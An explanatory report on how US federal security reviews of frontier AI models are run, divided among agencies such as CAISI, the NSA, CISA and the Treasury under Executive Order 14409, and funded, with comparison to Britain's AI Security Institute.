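# Who runs, funds and staffs US federal security reviews of frontier AI models

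## What a federal security review of an AI model is, and how it began

In a US federal security review of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, a government agency measures how much the model could help someone planning a serious attack with tasks such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The agency usually gets the model before the public does. The reviews cover frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced models of their day, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers provide the models voluntarily, under agreements with the Commerce Department and, since the summer of 2026, under a framework that President Donald Trump called for in Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409) of June 2.

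### How a review works

Most of what outsiders know about the procedure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center for AI. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The center can also keep testing a model after release.

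Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that lead a model to refuse requests for things like working attack code. When a model refuses, the examiner can't tell whether it could have written the code. Safeguards can also fail, because users find wordings that get around them, and a thief who copied the model's files could train the refusals away. An examiner who wants to know the worst case therefore starts by testing the model without them. CAISI also runs separate tests of how well the safeguards hold.

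Specialists most want to measure uplift, the difference between what a person can do with the model and what the same person could do without it. A model that recites a chemistry textbook gives little uplift, since the textbook is in the library, but one that spots why a novice's experiment keeps failing may give a lot. The obvious way to measure uplift is to give two similar groups the same task and let only one of them use the model, which is slow and expensive. The methods are not yet settled. NIST, the center's parent agency, opened a first public draft of guidance on the subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment only on November 24, 2026, with a deadline of February 22.

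Some of the work happens in classified settings, where examiners can draw on knowledge that companies generally lack about real weapons and adversaries. CAISI borrows people for this from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. They produce a measurement, and other officials then help decide whether the developer should delay the release, strengthen the safeguards or give the model first to people who defend networks.

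### Licenses, standards, purchases and companies' own tests

A security review under EO 14409 does not create a licensing requirement, which would make it unlawful to release a model without legal permission. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that it must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, warns that this approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review period is too short to find the risks.

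A standard sets out how to do something and does not apply to any particular model. CAISI works on standards as well as reviews, so the two are easy to confuse. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes one standards project, on the security and compatibility of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). A company could follow every resulting standard and still build a model that is very good at finding ways to break into a bank's network.

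The government buys frontier models as well as examining them, and procurement checks cover the ones it buys. Three days after EO 14409, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires military and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum also directs them to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

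Developers also test their own models, which they know better than any agency can, and they often publish some of the results. But they choose the tests and have a financial interest in the release date, which is the argument for an outside examiner. That argument would be stronger if the public could see the examiner's work. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government's first testing agreements made no provision for public transparency.

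### The agencies and their ordinary work

Apart from CAISI, every federal body in this field came to it from another job.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is the government's measurement laboratory and part of the Commerce Department. It keeps the official time with atomic clocks and has shaped the country's encryption standards, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). NIST is not a regulator. It houses CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. A different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, decides which sensitive goods and technologies companies may export.

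The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and protects the networks that carry the government's most sensitive information. It is part of the Defense Department, which appears in EO 14409 under its secondary title, the Department of War.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and can issue binding directives to the agencies that run them. It works with private operators of power grids or hospitals largely at their request. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two cases in which CISA staff simulated attacks on infrastructure organizations that had requested them. In one, they took over several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security team noticing. In the other, the defenders caught the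 first intrusion. Unlike these network tests, a model review examines a tool that an attacker might use.

The list also includes the Treasury, which manages the government's finances and handles its dealings with banks about cyber threats. Banks have a lot of old software to protect.

The Energy Department owns the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. Few other agencies can match the laboratories' scientists and supercomputers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) announced a program to combine these with the laboratories' data in one system for AI-assisted research. NIST signed a memorandum with the department's Office of Science in August 2026 to work on that program, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

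Two officials coordinate work across agencies. The National Cyber Director, in the White House, aligns their cybersecurity policy, and the Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies as a group. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also became the administration's AI chief on October 4, 2026.

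### The legal instruments

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* explains that each order has a number, appears in the Federal Register and cites the president's authority for issuing it. Presidents like orders because they are quick to issue, but a successor can cancel them just as quickly. An order binds agencies, and can bind companies only if a law passed by Congress already gives the president power over them.

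An executive order also cannot provide money. Congress does that through an appropriation, and EO 14409 applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations". An authorization is a separate act of Congress that permits a program and may cap its budget, but a program with an authorization and no appropriation has no money to spend.

Voluntary agreements cover some of what statutes don't. A developer and an agency agree on what the agency may see, when, and how it will protect trade secrets. The agency gets access sooner than it would through legislation, and the developer can still decline to take part. The blogger binarybreakaway, in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, thought that this freedom to decline could leave EO 14409 "dead on arrival". The forecast fit poorly with the record even then, since five large developers had already signed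 testing agreements with CAISI.

Export controls, which rest on existing statutes, forbid companies from sending certain goods or technologies abroad without the government's permission. The U.S. Department of Commerce used this power over AI chips when it allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia processors. Many controlled items, such as lasers and aircraft electronics, are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service sees EO 14409 as treating advanced AI models similarly. In June 2026 the administration went further and applied export controls to a frontier model from Anthropic. Knowing that the government has this power may make it harder for a developer to decline a voluntary review.

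### From the 2023 order to the order of June 2026

President Joe Biden signed the first major order on AI security reviews, EO 14110, on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. His administration also set up the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, inside NIST. An accompanying consortium of about 200 outside organizations was meant to advise on measurement. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found little public evidence of what the consortium did.

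The testing agreements that the institute announced with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 mattered more. They gave the institute access to the companies' major new models before and after release. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, treats them as the base for later agreements. The security review now had roughly its present form, though it had no basis in statute.

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived the repeal, but on June 3, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become the "pro-innovation" CAISI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the center would focus on "demonstrable risks" such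 as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and examine foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, which includes building human values into the systems, to AI security. That seems right about the purpose, but the core activity changed less. CAISI kept the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities, and continued testing models before release.

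In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policy recommendations for agencies across the government. The plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers and with help from agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. It also called on NIST and CAISI to work with outside experts on how organizations should respond when AI systems fail or cause harm. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a later workshop on this task with more than 400 participants. The plan was neither a law nor an appropriation, so it did not guarantee CAISI the resources to do this work.

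The matter reached the president because of cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding exploitable flaws in software. On May 5 NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined the companies that had testing agreements with CAISI. The White House meanwhile prepared an executive order and scheduled a signing ceremony for May 21, but Trump canceled the ceremony a few hours beforehand.

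Trump signed a revised version of the order on June 2, without ceremony. Like the abandoned draft, it presented early government access as voluntary. Developers would give agencies access for up to 30 days before other early users, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The revision also explicitly barred reading the order as a licensing requirement, a change highlighted by the Washington Times (2026). The White House had put off the harder question of rules for the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) put the defense of the government's computer systems first. Early access to models is one part of a broader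 cybersecurity order, and several of the order's tasks resemble ones in the Biden order that Trump had rescinded.

### The change of names in autumn 2026

On September 29, 2026, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*; Friesen, 2024, *What is Super Intelligence?*, a NASA explainer since updated). "It's not artificial. It's very powerful," he had explained that morning (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*).

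The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines "Super Intelligence" and "SI" by pointing to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. The new terms therefore cover the same technology, including simple programs that make recommendations, although in ordinary technical usage superintelligence means a system far beyond human ability. Agencies must use the new terms in websites, reports and letters. Older contracts and regulations can stay as they are, and statutes will keep the term "artificial intelligence" unless Congress amends them. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

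Agencies renamed their AI centers on their own initiative, although the order does not list any agency for renaming. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new term by the following day. By October 16, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's AI Security Center had become the Super Intelligence Security Center. Both names appear on the guidance for handling AI incidents that National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* examines. Federal records therefore list the testing center under three names: the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, CAISI until autumn 2026, and CAISSI after that.

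## Dividing the work: who leads, who decides and who is consulted

Under EO 14409, the Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) share the lead on the government's early look at frontier models. The Commerce Department has only an advisory role, although its testing center, CAISI, was already evaluating models before Trump signed the order. The Director of the NSA consults others but alone makes the "determination" about covered frontier models, the order's name for models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. It is not entirely clear what that determination includes.

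### The order clause by clause

Only section 3 of the order deals with reviews of models. Section 2, on defending computer systems, gives several of the same agencies other work in the same weeks. Section 4 is about prosecuting hackers. The table follows the Federal Register text and uses the due dates that the Congressional Research Service calculated. The order doesn't define "consult" or "coordinate". An official who must "consult" another body ordinarily has to listen to its views but doesn't need its consent. "Coordinate" suggests closer joint work.

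| Clause and task | Who leads or decides | Whom they must consult or coordinate with | Deadline (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a): strengthen the cyber defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, leads | No one named | July 2 |
| 2(b): strengthen the cyber defense of the Defense Department's own systems | Secretary of Defense leads | No one named | July 2 |
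| 2(c): issue directives for civilian federal systems; help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get defensive tools | Homeland Security, through CISA, leads | Consult: Office of Management and Budget (OMB, the White House budget office), national security adviser, National Cyber Director | July 2 |
| 2(d): set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury leads | Consult: National Cyber Director, Defense through the NSA, Homeland Security through CISA | July 2 |
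| 2(e): determine whether existing grant programs can pay for AI tools that detect flaws | OMB decides | Coordinate: National Cyber Director, CISA | July 2 |
| 2(f): expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management leads | No one named | August 1 |
| 3(a), first sentence: build a classified benchmarking process and determine the threshold for covered models | Treasury, Defense through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA lead jointly | Consult: White House Chief of Staff through the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, Commerce through NIST. Coordinate: other agencies as appropriate | August 1 |
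| 3(a), second sentence: make "such a determination" | Director of the NSA decides | Consult: National Cyber Director, science adviser, Director of CISA, other Defense representatives as appropriate | None of its own |
| 3(b): design the voluntary framework with developers | The same three departments lead jointly | The same bodies as in the first sentence of 3(a) | August 1 |
| 4: give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General leads | No one named | None |

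Section 2(c) gave CISA until July 2 to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Oddly, that deadline came before the agencies' August 1 deadline for working out which models were covered.

Section 3(b) is vague about who reviews the models. Developers give "the Federal Government" access to their models and work with it to choose trusted partners, but no clause assigns an agency to receive a model, test it or write up the results. The order mentions CAISI's parent, NIST, but not CAISI itself. CAISI can keep testing models under its agreements with developers, which predate the order and don't depend on it, but the order does not require the NSA Director to consider CAISI's findings. The voluntary framework, which the White House declared final on August 3, may settle some of this, but the administration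 has not published it.

### What the NSA Director determines

In the first sentence of Section 3(a), Trump directs the three lead departments to build a benchmarking process (a standard set of tests for comparing models) and to "determine the threshold" at which a model should count as covered. In the second, he assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA.

The only determination mentioned up to that point is the one about the threshold, so on a plain reading the Director sets it. But the previous sentence assigns that job to three departments. The two sentences could both be right if the departments prepare a threshold together and the Director makes the final decision.

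Alternatively, the three departments would jointly define which models are covered, and the Director would decide whether a given model meets that definition. This reading strains the grammar a little, since the first sentence mentions the designation of a model only in passing. But it makes better sense of the section as a whole. It gives each sentence a purpose, and section 3(b) assumes that someone will answer a developer who asks whether a model under development is covered.

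The choice of reading matters most to the Treasury, which the Director does not have to consult. If the determination sets the threshold, the Treasury has no guaranteed say in the final decision, even though the order names it first among the leads. If the determination is about individual models, the Treasury helps set the threshold but has no required role after that. NIST has a weaker role than the Treasury on either reading. The leads must consult it while they design the process, but the Director can make the determination without consulting it.

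Lawyers who advise companies on the order also differ on how to read it. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes the three agencies as setting the threshold together and omits the Director's separate power. Another firm, Ropes & Gray, describes a consortium led by the NSA and calls the NSA a gatekeeper. The order names no leader among the three, but this description may still prove fair in practice, because the NSA makes the final decision and holds most of the relevant secrets. Ropes & Gray also points out that, because the criteria are classified, a company may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and the public does not get its usual chance to comment on a federal standard.

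### When the lead agencies disagree

The order has no rule for settling disagreements among the leads. Formally, they are three cabinet secretaries, two of whom act through the head of an agency, and none can overrule the others. If the Treasury wanted a framework that got models to banks quickly, while the NSA wanted to limit them to fewer people for longer, the two would have to bargain or take the dispute to the White House. The National Cyber Director is the natural mediator, since the leads consult the Chief of Staff through that office, but section 3 gives the Cyber Director no power to settle disputes, so the decision would fall to the president, or the Chief of Staff speaking for him. The covered-model determination can't be deadlocked in this way, because the NSA Director can make it without anyone's agreement.

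Even the Congressional Research Service seems to have confused who does what under section 3. Its task list of July 9 splits the section into two items. The first, on the benchmarking process, has the NSA leading a group of the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and the Defense Department, but omits the Treasury and NIST. Those four bodies are the ones that take part in the NSA Director's determination, so the Service appears to have applied the second sentence of section 3(a) to the whole clause.

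The list's second item covers a framework for companies to disclose their models, with the Treasury named first and NIST included. But the first item also mentions a voluntary framework for early access, so the framework appears twice with different leads. In the order, the same three departments lead on both the benchmark and the framework. The document containing the list later describes section 3 correctly, as a job for the Treasury with Defense and Homeland Security, in consultation with NIST. A congressional aide who used only the list might leave the Treasury out of a hearing on the benchmark.

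### The clause against mandatory licensing

Section 3(c) of the Federal Register text rules out reading the section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This applies to every new AI model, frontier models among them, whether a company is still building it or is ready to release it.

Legally, this clause is a rule for interpreting section 3, so an agency can't cite that section as its authority to require developers to get a permit. The clause restricts the government less than it seems to, because section 3 cites no statute that would let the president impose that requirement on companies.

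The clause also leaves the government other ways to impose requirements, because it applies only to "this section" and section 5 preserves agencies' authority under other laws. That authority includes export controls, which the administration used against an Anthropic model in the same month. The Congressional Research Service says this required Anthropic to suspend access to the model, and suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' willingness to comply with the order. Congress could also pass a licensing law.

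Developers also cannot enforce section 3(c) in court, because under section 5 the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer who thought an agency was turning the voluntary review into a permit requirement would have to argue that the agency had no statutory power to do so, an argument it could make without section 3(c). The clause does state clearly and publicly that a company may decline, which helps a company that wants to do so by making it awkward for an official to insist.

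Both law firms think that pressure to take part could also come from the courts. McDermott warns that the voluntary process could become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a reasonable company, and Ropes & Gray makes the same point about voluntary frameworks that most of an industry joins. If every other large developer submits its models for review, a developer that refused would have to explain why if a criminal used its model to shut down a hospital. Refusing could therefore be unwise even if the order allows it.

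### What NSPM-11 adds

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, covers the AI that military and intelligence agencies use themselves. It overlaps with EO 14409 because those agencies want many of the same models and have to learn how to test them. NSPM-11 is addressed to 15 officials, including the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and the Treasury but not the Secretary of Commerce.

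Section 5(f) sets the task most relevant to model reviews. It gave the Defense Department, through the NSA Director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security work. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods before any publication. Section 5(e) also required the same intelligence and defense officials to write a joint strategy on managing AI risks, including baseline security practices, in coordination with Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury. None of these officials has to consult CAISI, although it also works on test methods. The government could easily end up testing the same model with one set of methods when buying it and another when reviewing it.

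EO 14409 does not name the Energy Department, but the memorandum gives it several jobs. The department develops AI for national security missions through the Genesis Mission, and it helps plan secure computing facilities and an AI "test range", a place to try out systems for military and intelligence uses. The test range depends on funding from Congress. Together with Defense, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, Energy also had to start exchanges through which national security agencies can share data and models.

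EO 14409 doesn't name the Director of National Intelligence either. Under NSPM-11, the Director prioritizes collecting intelligence on foreign AI. If that intelligence reaches reviewers, it could help them judge whether an American model would give an adversary anything new.

The NSA's AI Security Center, since renamed, has a protective role. KVIA's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023) reported that General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, placed it inside an existing unit that works with private industry to secure the defense supply chain. NSPM-11 directs Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA (through this center) to form partnerships with willing companies to secure their most advanced AI. The threats NSPM-11 names include malicious distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's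 answers. The partnerships can include joint exercises in which testers play the attackers, help with vetting employees, and better protection for data centers. The NSA may therefore help guard a developer's model while the NSA Director decides whether that model is covered.

Under the memorandum, the government could drop a developer as a supplier and keep testing its models. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including the one that no supplier may be able to switch off a system the military depends on. But agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, and testing arrangements are a permitted reason. A ban on a developer also may not stop an agency from using its models. According to RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China* (2026), a secondhand account of another outlet's reporting,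 the NSA got around a Pentagon ban on Anthropic to use Mythos.

The same account describes a reorganization of the NSA under General Joshua Rudd, its director since March 2026. He plans five new organizations, including one for AI, each under a "mission director", and wants them at full capacity by mid-January 2027. The agency never fully carried out its last big restructuring, in 2016, which frustrated staff. The timing is unlucky because the NSA is rearranging its AI work in the first year in which its director must make determinations under EO 14409.

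### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, headed by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The four report to Trump and his Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, but the announcement that Hindustan Times quotes lists only the four leaders.

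None of the four represents CISA, NIST or the NSA, but Michael has an interest in adopting AI. The Pentagon's main AI office has reported to him since August 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

The Wall Street Journal obtained the force's charter. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* relays that the force will review AI's risks and how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents. It will then recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* also lists biosecurity and standards, and says the work could continue or move elsewhere after the first 120 days.

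Clayton owes a report on risks, opportunities and the proper federal role at the end of those 120 days. The report is due on February 1, 2027, if the period began with the announcement. However, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) described the force as starting work only on October 16, and if the period began then, the report is due on February 13.

None of this amends EO 14409. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA still share the lead, the NSA Director still makes the determination, Commerce still only advises, and section 3(c) still applies. The task force can recommend changes to all of it, but the words "existing authorities" suggest that it has no new power over agencies or companies. Its legal origin is also a little unclear. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* says the executive order of September 29 directed its creation,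 whereas the same outlet's article on the Pentagon's AI office says Trump formed it later.

The force may still change who has influence. Clayton had no role in EO 14409, but he now leads a body with direct access to the president. As intelligence director, he also oversees the NSA. The lead agencies consult Wiles under section 3, and the force also reports to her. If the Treasury and the NSA disagree over the framework, they are likely to take the dispute to the force. It also matters that the force covers biosecurity, because the threshold for covered models depends only on cyber capabilities.

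So far the force has produced demands and meetings. In mid-October, according to Stan, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". In early December, company representatives met administration officials to discuss the voluntary self-policing accord they had signed in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) gives the resulting dates, including a deadline of January 31, 2027, for the first meeting of the independent committee that will judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord. The force does not appear to have published any interim findings by then.

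Other departments have begun to organize around it. Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a Justice Department task force by a memorandum of October 13 and made it the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. The task force also sorts out overlapping investigations, recommends enforcement priorities and drafts guidance on prosecuting AI-related crimes, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It gives the Justice Department a unit to handle section 4 of EO 14409 but does not affect who reviews models.

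Some of the work could move outside the government. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up their own organization for safety and security standards. The agencies would then review models from developers that had written their own rules.

### Is it sensible to divide the work?

There is a good case for involving several agencies, because no single one has everything a review needs. The NSA knows how skilled attackers get into networks, and it has the cleared staff and secure buildings that a classified benchmark requires, but it probably knows little about small-town water utilities. CISA deals with such utilities all the time, and the Treasury deals with banks. Those connections matter once the government helps choose trusted partners, because someone has to know which utilities and banks could actually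 use a powerful model to find and fix their own weak points.

Sharing the lead may also restrain the NSA, whose interests are mixed. It breaks into foreign networks, so it can exploit unrepaired software flaws, and it may want a powerful model for its own operations. CISA and the Treasury represent the people who need those flaws repaired. The restraint is weaker than it could be, though, because on the determination itself the NSA Director must consult CISA but needn't follow its advice, and doesn't have to consult the Treasury.

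The drawback of this division is that no single office is accountable for the result. If a model went through early access without trouble and a criminal group then used it to cut off a city's electricity, the NSA could truthfully say that the model fell below the threshold, CISA and the Treasury that they had only designed the framework, and CAISI that no one had been required to consult it. The Congressional Research Service raised an early version of this problem when it noted that the order leaves unclear which organizations should do technical work such as building the benchmark.

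CAISI's position is harder to defend. Its staff have tested unreleased models and know the developers, but the order names their parent agency as just one of several bodies to consult on the design of the process. Informal contact surely helps, since CAISI already borrows experts from other agencies. But if its testers found something alarming in a model that had passed the classified benchmark, the order would give them no formal way to raise it with the NSA Director.

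There is a diplomatic drawback as well. Ropes & Gray expect that foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American signals intelligence agency, and that their home governments may object. Such companies would find it easier to start with a civilian testing center.

Some critics want a different agency to lead, which would be up to Congress. The problem with the testers is easier to fix. Trump could amend the second sentence of section 3(a) to require the NSA Director to consult NIST as well. The NSA would still make the decision and would not have to reveal its secrets.

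## Paying for reviews

EO 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA new work without new money, so they have to use budgets that Congress wrote before the order. Section 2(e), which calls for a search for usable grant programs, is the closest the order comes to finding funds.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for its new clearinghouse for software flaws in fiscal 2027, the budget year that began on October 1, 2026. The president's budget had come out in April (Government Executive, *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget*, 2026), before he signed the order in June. The next regular chance is the fiscal 2028 budget, so dedicated money for the clearinghouse may not arrive before October 2027. The Service also says it is unclear who will pay for the extra cybersecurity tools that the order promises to states and local authorities.

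### CAISI's budget

CAISI's budget is small and mostly public, yet the published figures for 2026 range from $10 million to $15 million.

The $10 million comes from Congress. In fiscal 2026 it gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for work on AI, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement that accompanied the spending law as allowing "up to" $10 million for the center, so the Commerce Department could spend less and still comply. The Associated Press gives the same annual figure in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

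NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives a slightly higher figure for CAISI's existing base, $11 million. The extra $1 million may come from NIST's wider AI program, which received $56 million, compared with the $55 million in the letter.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reaches about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund. It describes the award as a loan split across two years. Congress created the fund in 2017 to help civilian agencies modernize their technology quickly. MeriTalk reported in July 2024 that $10 million would go to the Commerce Department for the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The official notice, the General Services Administration's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), gives a combined total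 of $13.8 million for that award and one to the Energy Department.

NIST's accounts only partly match Transformer's sum. They show $4.3 million from the General Services Administration "for IT modernization" in fiscal 2025 and nothing from it in fiscal 2026. The entry doesn't include the fund's name, but the sender and amount are roughly right for the first half of the award. NIST may still have been spending that money in 2026, so $15 million could be a fair estimate of what CAISI had available. $10 million is a better estimate of what CAISI can expect every year.

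### The request for 2027

The administration wants to more than double CAISI's budget, to $27 million. NIST asked for another $16 million and 34 more positions for the center. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models. AI was the only NIST program for which the president requested an increase. He proposed cutting NIST as a whole from $1.85 billion to $854 million, although two-thirds of that reduction would come from dropping one-time projects that members of Congress had added.

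A June presentation by NIST's budget staff gives $28 million instead of $27 million (Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*). The difference seems to come from inflation. NIST's whole AI program would grow by $17 million over what Congress provided in 2026, but by only $16 million after adjusting the 2026 amount for rising costs. The presentation's figure for CAISI seems to include the full $17 million.

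In its request, NIST proposed to measure the value of the extra money by the number of reports published on frontier models, with a target of eight in 2027 with the increase and four without it. But in June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. If that continues, CAISI will miss the target however much money it gets.

Congress has not settled the funding. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill that funds NIST by 32 votes to 28 on May 13, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratory programs, which include AI, $725.4 million, according to Gates and Szakal. That is slightly less than the president requested and $118.5 million less than in 2026, so a large increase for CAISI would require cuts to other laboratory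 work. The Senate's draft followed in November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms.

By November 24 the House had passed only three of the 12 annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A continuing resolution, a temporary law that mostly holds spending at the previous year's level, funded agencies until December 11. CAISI therefore began fiscal 2027 with roughly its old budget, although the NSA, the Treasury and CISA had by then finished the framework that could bring it more models.

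In early December, the most likely outcome was another stopgap funding bill. The White House budget office had sent Congress a list of exceptions for one lasting until March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). The exceptions Akin mentions include a moon program, submarines and missile defense, but not AI testing. If Congress agreed, CAISI would spend half the budget year at the old funding level, and the Democratic majorities that take over in January would help decide the rest. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) pointed out that if Congress passed nothing, the government would face its third funding lapse of the year. A lapse could be a particular problem for reviews, because early access to a model lasts at most 30 days and might run out while the testers were off work.

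### The comparison with Britain

The UK government's counterpart to CAISI, the AI Security Institute, reports funding of £66 million a year. That is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026.

The British budget is 8.9 times CAISI's $10 million appropriation, 8.1 times its $11 million base and 5.9 times the $15 million Transformer reports for CAISI. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, and Transformer calls the British budget almost six times as large, so they disagree mainly about how much money CAISI has.

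The British institute's £66 million does not include the value of its priority access to a public computing program worth more than £1.5 billion. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The technology trade body techUK listed the same sum after the Budget in *Budget Bytes* (2026). Neither source specifies how many years the money covers, so it can't simply be added to the annual figure.

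The ratio exaggerates the difference between the two countries' efforts, because CAISI borrows specialists from other agencies whose salaries don't appear in its budget, and the British institute spends part of its budget on outside research. Even so, CAISI would need a great deal of borrowed labor to make up $79 million a year.

### CISA, the NSA and the Energy Department

CISA is much larger than CAISI, but almost none of its published budget is for reviewing models. The president proposed cutting that budget. Senate appropriators instead proposed raising it by about $77 million from 2026, to about $2.68 billion for fiscal 2027, MeriTalk reported in November. Their plan includes more than $60 million to hire for critical positions.

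It also sets aside at least $5 million for AI-enabled penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system to find its weak points, and for related automated assessments. The money would help defend civilian agencies' own systems by protecting the AI they use and helping them withstand attackers who use AI. It is not meant for testing frontier models, though CISA might learn things from the work that help in a review. Like the proposal for NIST, the Senate proposal was only a draft.

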